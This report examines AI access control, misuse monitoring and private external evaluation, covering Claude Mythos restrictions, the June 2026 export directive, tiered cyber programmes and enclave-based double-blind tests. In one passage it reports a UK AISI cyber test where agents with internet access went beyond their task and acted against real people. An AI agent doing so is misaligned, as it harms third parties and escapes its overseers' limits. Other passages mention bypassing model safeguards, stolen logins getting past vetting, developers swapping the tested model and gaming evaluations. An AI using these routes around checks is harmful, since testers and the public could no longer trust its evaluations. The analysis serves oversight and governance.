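Anthropic and OpenAI each write the software that determines what counts as suspicious in their own systems, and both have described the targets only in broad terms. As with SecureDNA's list of hazards, some secrecy makes evasion harder, but customers then cannot easily tell whether the rules cover only misuse.

An alert that contains no user content can still reveal sensitive information if someone chooses what triggers it. An alert with eight categories and four levels of severity has only 32 possible values, too few to leak a document. But if a developer secretly added a rule to detect work on a particular corporate takeover, a single alert from a law firm would reveal that the firm was advising on it. Anthropic's short-lived policy of giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems suggests that a developer could have a commercial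 motive for adding such a rule. A government could also order a developer to search for other material, as critics feared would happen with Apple's plan to scan photos.

Customers receive alerts too, so they might notice a strange category, but they would find it harder to detect a rule that alerted only the developer. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the software and is in the best position to see what leaves it, which is an advantage over having the developer run its own scanner. But customers would have to rely on Amazon or Google to look and to disclose what they find, so this isn't a public check.

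Private inference could help if OpenAI ran the detection rules inside an enclave and let an independent auditor inspect each version. Attestation would then show customers that the auditor had approved the version in use. This is difficult because attackers adapt, so the rules have to change often, and each new version needs another inspection. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

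The developers also keep the power to cut off service. OpenAI uses the signals it receives to decide whether to act against a customer. A customer who thinks the decision is a mistake can appeal to OpenAI by sharing relevant information, which may mean handing over the transcripts the customer wanted to keep private. Anthropic's usage policy and immediate filters also still apply under EFS.

Anthropic also decides which models fall under the retention rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists four additions since June, most recently Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Large customers have some influence over these decisions, since Anthropic changed its policy after they complained and OpenAI made a competing offer. Participants in the consultation included a quarter of the 100 largest American companies (the Fortune 100) and every American bank that regulators consider important to the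 global financial system.

### Users without the protection

People with individual accounts had no comparable influence, and neither company's system covers them. Anthropic keeps conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans, and OpenAI does not offer zero retention on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise customers of the Mythos-class models. A journalist who uses a personal account to investigate a powerful company therefore has less protection from the developer's reviewers than the company does.

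Small businesses can apply for EFS, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form does not guarantee access. The cost of storage should not be the main obstacle. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and Jon Turow, its head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial". But companies also need someone to answer the alerts, and a company of ten people rarely has a security team. Some small companies may get zero retention through another company's product, since Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude pass the temporary exemption on to their eligible business customers.

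Even eligible companies have to be careful about which features they use, because EFS does not automatically cover all of them. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform it covers requests through the main programming interface, but does not automatically extend to files that customers upload separately, batch job results or sessions with agents that Anthropic hosts.

Extending the design to individuals would require someone else to review the alerts. A bank has a security team that is separate from the employee under suspicion, but a person with a private account would receive the alerts about their own behaviour. Under Apple's photo plan, the company would have done the review once an account passed a threshold, but an independent body could do it instead. Private inference could at least hide individuals' unflagged conversations from the developer. Shekar, who leads that project at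 OpenAI, called the November test the first step towards private AI for everyone and said that the company was acquiring more of the computing capacity this requires.

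## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and its successors

Customer-held logs protect people who already use a model, but the developer still decides who can use it. In 2026 the most disputed decision of this kind concerned Claude Mythos, a family of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. In June the American government intervened, and for two weeks it had more say than Anthropic over who could use the models.

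### Structured access

Anthropic relied on structured access, and Shevlane (2022) explains the reasoning behind it in *Structured Access*. Publishing an AI model's file lets people copy the model as well as use it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model only within set limits.

The developer then needs two sets of controls. Controls on use limit who may use the model and for what, through the model's training or through rules such as vetting and quotas. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from retraining or copying the model to escape those limits.

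Shevlane thought that publishing a model with something held back was a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had full use of it. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 had a similar problem. OpenAI published the smaller versions first because it believed they would write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

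OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, and Shevlane treats it as an early example of structured access. Both users and the companies building applications on it needed approval. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for this arrangement.

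He also expected the objection that structured access centralises power in developers. He replied that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it, and he doubted that wide release mainly helps the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mostly help the police, and employees can't put workplace surveillance software on their boss's computer. People would share in the developer's power only if governments or independent bodies set rules for access. One of his suggestions was a central library of models, overseen by a body that would make standardised decisions about who could use each model.

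### Project Glasswing

No such body existed in April 2026, so Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not release the model generally. Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both programs had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement, which makes the examples easier to trust than a benchmark score.

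Anthropic reasoned that defenders should get a head start because other developers, some of whom might be careless, would soon have similar models. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

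On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them suppliers of power, water or health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any of their software could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the new organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

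This explained in general terms why Anthropic started where it did, but gave organisations outside the programme little idea of how to get in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic. The choice of launch partners also affected competition, since they included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose rivals could not use the model unless Anthropic admitted them too.

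A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of the new Mythos 5. Fable passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security requests would also go to the weaker model. Existing Mythos users could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

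### The June directive

Meanwhile, the American government had begun to claim a role. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework that Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) describes as voluntary. Developers could offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to the Stimson Center, a new "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" would coordinate the screening.

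Ten days later the administration used a compulsory power instead. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to immediately suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

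The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It considered the finding minor and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

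Under structured access, a developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, which Shevlane had counted as an advantage. The directive showed that a government can also force a withdrawal. With one letter to one company, the government removed a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. It could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

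Outsiders had no good way to judge whether the order was justified. The government might have had serious evidence that it could not publish. It also had a quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Stimson Center noted that this history raised understandable fears of officials using safety tools to discipline a company. The strongest evidence against pure retaliation is that the administration restricted OpenAI too. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and had given the authorities the partners' details.

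The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that these organisations would not need an export licence, even for their foreign employees, but that companies not on the approved list still would. The government now controlled the list instead of Anthropic. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how officials had picked the companies or why they had excluded the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The approval covered only organisations in the United States, so foreign members of Glasswing presumably had to wait.

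The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although the executive order had made review voluntary. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Such a scale could have narrowed the June dispute, which was largely about how serious one finding was. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse terms. Bove points out that it was preparing to go public while the government could apparently switch off its main products at any time.

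*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. If developers do this, a future order could spare most customers, but developers would have to collect proof of identity from many people who have done nothing suspicious.

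### The three-tier programme

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams weaker safeguards on other Claude models. People outside the programme still get models that block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Members get Mythos and other leading models, with fewer blocks at each higher tier. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

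| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Also authorised simulated attacks and writing attack tools | Also authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
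| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government ID and sometimes a live photo. Organisations applying for the upper tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It also requires members to accept log retention unless they are exempt.

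Applicants can now see what evidence Anthropic accepts, some of which comes from bodies it does not control. A company that tests other firms' security can apply for Red Team Access with a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. This is considerably better than the process in the spring, when organisations had to lobby. Meeting the conditions still does not guarantee approval.

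Anthropic remains the judge of its own decisions about access. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the help page describes no way to appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The US government's role in Specialized Access affects foreign organisations most. A European grid operator that wants to use it to test its own network has to satisfy an American company and go through a review involving the American government. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, which limits the problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members did not need new approval for the models they already used.

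Membership covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security company that wants to use the models for clients must get each service approved separately. In early December, security companies could not yet apply to sell products that let customers prompt the model directly. This restriction is reasonable because such products could let people avoid the vetting. But Anthropic sells its own security scanner, Claude Security, so it sets terms for companies it may compete with.

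Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations five times each. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, practically the same rate.

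On these tasks, the technical safeguards did not slow a Red Team user. That tier still has some safeguards, for example against deploying ransomware, but protection depends mostly on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do. The Defense result suggests that a thief who stole a member's login would get little help with an attack. It does not show how often the safeguards interrupt honest defenders, because all the tasks were attacks.

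### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI adopted a similar system soon after Anthropic. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter quotes a TechCrunch headline that says OpenAI did this after "dissing" Anthropic for limiting Mythos. By June OpenAI was offering vetted researchers and organisations a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, to help them find software flaws and study malware.

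Both companies thus sell a model with more restrictions to the public and one with fewer to people they have vetted. Axios observed that this lets them limit dangerous capabilities and still make money from them. The commercial motive could favour wide access, because every admitted organisation is a potential customer. It could also lead a company to admit large customers before a volunteer whose code is widely used.

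### Results

Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Help Net Security reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of any severity by the end of July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as critical or high severity.

The totals are rough because they come from 33 reports by a limited number of partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with models already on sale. Even if the totals are much too high, defenders still learned about thousands of serious flaws early.

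Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It had little reason to play down its programme's success, although reporting a remaining danger also helps to justify continued restrictions.

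The evidence of unauthorised use is much weaker. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported that American officials were concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. This second-hand account doesn't establish that anyone used the model in an attack. The concern is reasonable, since someone with a stolen login can bypass any vetting. This is presumably why members must replace their access keys at least every seven days and will soon have to give up long-lived keys altogether.

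### How long a restriction can last

Restricting access to Mythos protects people only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six to nine months. By that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Mozilla's later estimate of just over four months would have put it in August. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

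The first two estimates describe models in general, and hacking ability could spread faster or slower. All three suggest that the restriction delays attackers by months. How much that delay helps depends on how fast people can repair software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners find 10,000 serious flaws at the start and fix 1,500 a month. Then 4,000 flaws are still open if attackers get an equal model after four months, and none are if they get it after seven.

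The Stimson Center argued in June that effort should go into faster patching, better detection of intrusions and support for open models, which users can inspect and adapt to local needs. The administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the country's cybersecurity agency. Stimson also warned that restrictions encourage other countries to turn to Chinese models, because the June directive had shown that Washington could cut off access to American ones at will.

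Supporters of restriction answer that resilience takes time to build. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers and defenders would have received it on the same day. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, whereas defenders have to confirm it, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. Stimson conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, so the two positions are closer than they seem. A restriction makes repairs easier to finish, but the delay is wasted if nobody makes them.

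Anthropic's early spending leaned towards finding flaws. Its $100 million in credits paid for use of its own model, while $4 million in cash went to organisations that support open-source maintainers, who have to do much of the fixing. The balance has shifted somewhat since October, when Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans and promised to send engineers to help protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

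The larger disagreement is about how quickly to widen access. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It said that it was working towards general release, but that its safeguards were not strong and precise enough and that, to its knowledge, no other developer's were either. The October programme is its main step towards wider access in the meantime. If an open-weight model catches up before most defenders get access, the restriction will hinder defenders more than attackers. Developers could reduce that risk by deciding in advance when a restriction ends, for instance once an open-weight model matches the restricted one on agreed tests.

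### Other ways to choose who gets in

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing. This resembles Shevlane's proposal. In October Anthropic kept admissions within its own programme and brought in the US government for the top tier. Its use of outside accreditations partly tests independent criteria, since other bodies decide who earns the accreditations but Anthropic chooses which ones count.

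Under a fully independent body, a security company's access would no longer depend on a developer that might be its competitor. People could also have compared the government's list in June with the body's published criteria. Those criteria would not have stopped the government from issuing the directive, so the body's decisions would need some legal force. The body would also control access itself, and companies would lobby it as they lobbied Anthropic.

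An appeal process would be easier to add. Applicants would need a written reason for the decision, a deadline for the appeal and a different reviewer to decide it. This would probably help small applicants most, since a large bank can already call someone at Anthropic. It wouldn't have to make misuse easier, because rejected applicants would stay out unless their appeal succeeded, and Anthropic could suspend a suspicious member immediately and hear the appeal afterwards. The written reasons would have to be brief enough that attackers couldn't use them to learn how to pass. For the June directive, an appeal would have required officials to show their evidence to someone outside the administration, in private if necessary.

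Gatekeepers already compete to some extent, since a defender whom Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI. But each additional gatekeeper also gives attackers another chance to get access. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three developers independently refuses 20% of honest applicants and admits 5% of attackers. An honest applicant who tries all three would then have a 0.8% chance of being refused by all of them, and an attacker who does the same would have about a 14% chance of being admitted by at least one.

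| Rule for getting a dangerous capability | Honest applicants shut out | Attackers who get in |
|---|---|---|
| One developer decides | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three can admit | 0.8% | 14% |
| All three must agree | 49% | 0.01% |

The tradeoff is the same as in threshold control. In practice, mistakes would not be independent. A self-taught researcher with no credentials might be rejected everywhere for the same reason, so competition would help such people less than the table suggests.

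Competing developers also offer little protection against a government that can direct all of them. In late June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both limiting their newest models to small groups known to the American authorities, and a defender refused access by one had little reason to expect it from the other. Shevlane had hoped that developers could use structured access to refuse governments that wanted AI for political repression. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon some uses, but a developer will find this harder if the government it refuses can take away its customers. A developer in another country would be a more independent alternative for both defenders and attackers.

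## Testing AI models without either side revealing its secrets

Independent tests could help settle disputes like the one in June over Fable 5's safeguards, but the tester and the developer each have something to protect. A government testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may have questions too dangerous to share. The developer's model cost a great deal to build, and anyone who got a copy could run it without safeguards.

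Usually either the tester or the developer has to trust the other completely. A tester who sends questions through the developer's service reveals them to the developer, even if the contract forbids keeping them. A developer who hands over the model's weights (its parameters) has to trust the tester not to copy or lose them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that current methods protect the tester's secrets especially poorly. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no developer that has given an outside tester a frontier model's weights so that the tester could keep its questions private.

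A model that has trained on a test's leaked questions may score well without being any safer. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that, on their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Arms inspectors have long faced a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the warheads it presents are real, but it won't let foreign inspectors study their design. Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", equipment that measures the warhead but keeps the sensitive measurements from the inspector. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains that such barriers make the equipment more complex and hard to certify, because the host has to be sure that it leaks nothing and the inspector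 that nobody rigged it to pass a fake.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes an alternative that avoids taking the secret measurement. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers introduced in the 1980s.

A version with beads shows how it works. The host has two sealed boxes. The inspector accepts one as genuine, and it contains 37 beads. The host claims that the other box contains the same number but doesn't want to reveal it. The two sides agree on a total of 100, and the host secretly puts 63 beads into each of two jars. The inspector decides at random which jar goes with which box, pours each pair together and counts. Both totals come to 100, so the boxes held the same number of beads, and the inspector has seen only the agreed total.

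Suppose the second box is a fake with 30 beads. Two jars of 63 would give totals of 100 and 93, which would expose the host. The host could instead fill one jar with 63 beads and the other with 70, but it must do so before the inspector chooses which jar goes with which box. Half the time, the inspector pairs them as the host hoped and both totals are 100. Otherwise the totals are 107 and 93. If they repeat the test five times with fresh jars, the host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping every time, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. A failed test also reveals the difference between the boxes' bead counts, so the host can be sure of keeping its secret only if it is honest.

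For warheads, the method uses neutrons instead of beads. Inspectors send a beam of high-energy neutrons through each object onto an array of detectors, which record how many get through at each point. The host has preloaded every array with the "negative" of the genuine warhead's image, with high counts where few neutrons get through and low counts where many do. If the object matches, the image and negative add up to the same total everywhere, and the inspectors see a blank picture. In the team's simulations the total was 5,000, which would typically vary by about 70 because neutrons arrive at random, so a single detector could miss a very small difference.

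The method has worked in a laboratory as well as in simulations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared physical objects without revealing sensitive information about them. But Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the protocol as template matching, so it can only show that one object matches another, and if the reference warhead is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass.

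### The enclave tests

Testing an AI model takes more than checking for a match, because testers have to question the model and read its answers. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has run such tests inside secure enclaves, which can process both sides' secrets without revealing either side's to the other.

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used public material in place of each side's secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the government's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time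 agreeing on what to run.

The first test with real secrets followed in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind loaded the weights and code of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which audits AI companies, loaded prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran in Google's cloud on a single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, alongside an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

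Before sending anything, each side had to know what the machine would do with it. In the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, both sides learn this through a five-step attestation process.

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
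2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, and changing any layer changes its fingerprint.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip then signs a report that contains the fingerprints, the new public key and a random number that the user has just sent.
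4. The tester and the developer each check the signature and the random number, and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use.
5. If everything matches, each side sends its secrets over a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.

The random number proves that the report is new. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclave system originally left the number out. An attacker who broke in once could have saved a valid report and its keys, then used them indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine. Meta fixed the flaw before launch.

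A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program produced it. The full design therefore lets anyone rebuild the software from public code and get the same fingerprint. If somebody substitutes a different program, a single person can expose the substitution by rebuilding the original and publishing the mismatch.

Attestation protects both sides from the owner of the machine, but they also need protection from each other. The developer's code for running the model and the tester's code for grading it may both contain trade secrets. But if the developer hides part of its code, the hidden part could copy the tester's questions and send them out. OpenMined's design lets each side black out parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. Adding two arrays of numbers, for instance, can't send anything over a network. The program runs only after both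 sides approve it. This is threshold control with two keyholders, either of whom can block the test.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and some small-scale figures. Neither organisation published a safety score for the model.

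### How close the test came to real conditions

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, calls the tested model, Flash Lite, "frontier class", which is generous. Google described Flash Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it had been on general sale for a year. It also fitted on one chip, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would need at least 13 H100s.

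Encryption slows each chip very little, according to NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite NVIDIA's measurements showing a slowdown of under 5%, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal speed for its newer chips, with protection across as many as eight of them. These figures don't show whether the method works for a model spread over many machines, where the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the framework on which AVERI bases its work, said in January that such tests would need significant efficiency improvements before they were practical for frontier systems. It was written before the Gemini test, but that test also used a small model.

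The test also left out parts of the design. Google's engineers found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system, because private signing keys go into each build. An outside body has validated the build process, which is weaker than letting anyone check the result.

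Tests of hacking ability would be harder still, because they often involve AI agents that use tools over many steps, sometimes with internet access, and an enclave works by cutting off routes to the outside. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents with internet access went beyond what their task allowed and acted against real people. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, responded with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. In an enclave, the developer and the cloud company could not watch the agents at all, so the two sides would have to build any monitoring into the program they approved.

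Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because a model that altered its surroundings would change the fingerprint and stop the machine. This would require repeated checks, but according to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup. An agent could also do harm through a connection it was allowed to use, without altering any software.

### The companies behind the guarantee

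An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. This protection is strongest when neither company has a stake in the test. In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, ran the data centre, and signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI was relying on Intel and NVIDIA, and partly on Google itself, to protect its questions from Google.

Any test of this kind requires trusting the chip makers, because their lowest layers of software are closed and outsiders can't rebuild them. Someone who obtained a chip's secret key could also sign false reports. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have published physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclave technology.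 These attacks need access to the machine, which Google had in this case. Google would have risked a great deal to see a few test prompts, so AVERI's trust was probably reasonable. A foreign government with secret questions about weapons might judge the risk differently.

That government would also notice that Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. The US government can give orders to all three, even though they compete and have separate shareholders, much as one president could give orders to both of Clipper's keyholders. Singapore's institute accepted this arrangement for prompts about local content.

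The tester could host the machine in its own building. A standard from the company OPAQUE, described by Help Net Security, keeps a model encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. A government could use something similar to test a model in its own secure facility, but the developer would then bear the risk of physical attack. A data centre that neither side controls would be fairer to both. In OpenMined's design, the party that sets up the enclave gains only the extra power to switch it off.

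### Proofs that need no special chip

A cryptographic proof could remove the chip maker from this arrangement. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test questions and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the answers came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

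Checking a calculation can be much quicker than repeating it. Most of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check the answer, a verifier can multiply the second table by a column of 1,000 random numbers, then multiply the first table by the result. If the claimed answer is right, multiplying it by the same random column gives the same final result. This check takes three million multiplications, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass if the random numbers come from a large enough range. Proof systems combine shortcuts like this with methods that keep the tables hidden.

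The developer has to do much more work than the verifier. Besides running the model, the developer must convert the model's calculations into a form it can prove and then produce the proof. The Gemini test shows that an enclave can already run a commercial model at close to normal speed. Cryptographic proofs of training are less mature, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists them as a research priority.

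These proofs also hide the weights but not the questions, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. The developer can't retrain the model for that test, since the commitment has already fixed the weights, but it can use the questions to prepare for the next one. A government whose questions are dangerous to reveal would therefore gain little from these proofs.

| Method | Who can see the questions | Who can see the weights | Whom the two sides rely on |
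|---|---|---|---|
| Tester uses the developer's service | Tester and developer | Developer | The developer |
| Developer hands over the model | Tester | Tester and developer | The tester |
| Secure enclave | Tester | Developer | The chip makers and whoever verifies the attestation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Tester and developer | Developer | The developer, to keep the questions private |

Secure multi-party computation could in principle hide both secrets without an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists it among the technologies OpenMined draws on, but both of OpenMined's tests with AI developers used enclaves, which can run a large model much faster.

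Proofs of training show how a developer used its computing power. Suppose that inspectors know of 10,000 chips, which can do 300,000 chip-days of work in 30 days. If the developer proves that 270,000 chip-days went into models it has declared, at most 30,000 remain, which limits how large a secret model trained on those chips that month could be. The proof doesn't cover chips that the inspectors don't know about, so it can't show that the developer has no other model.

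### What a valid result leaves open

Even a perfect proof of the test results can't show that the tested model is the one the public uses. Like the inspector with the reference warhead, AVERI had to rely on what it was told, because it couldn't look at the weights of the model Google presented as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A developer could load a more cautious version for the test, or change the model a week later. To rule this out, the developer would have to commit to one set of weights and prove that those weights produced the answers it gives customers.

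An easier check would be to send harmless questions to both the tested model and the public service and compare the answers. This might reveal a large change, but small differences are harder to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* says researchers still need to establish the limits of methods for detecting changed weights from outside.

Sometimes the tester wants a different model from the public one. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, says that developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a version shows what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, which a test of the public version might miss. The tester still has to know how the version it tests is related to the public one.

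A developer can also choose which results to mention. Trask, Messing and colleagues recall a company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking site and published only the best score. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. A single tester running all 27 in an enclave would at least have known about the other 26, but if several testers had each run a few, none would have known about them all.

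A proof also cannot show that the test was good, because an enclave will run weak questions as correctly as demanding ones. Secrecy makes it harder for other experts to notice weak questions. The tester could let a few outside specialists review the questions in confidence, or publish old questions once it has replaced them.

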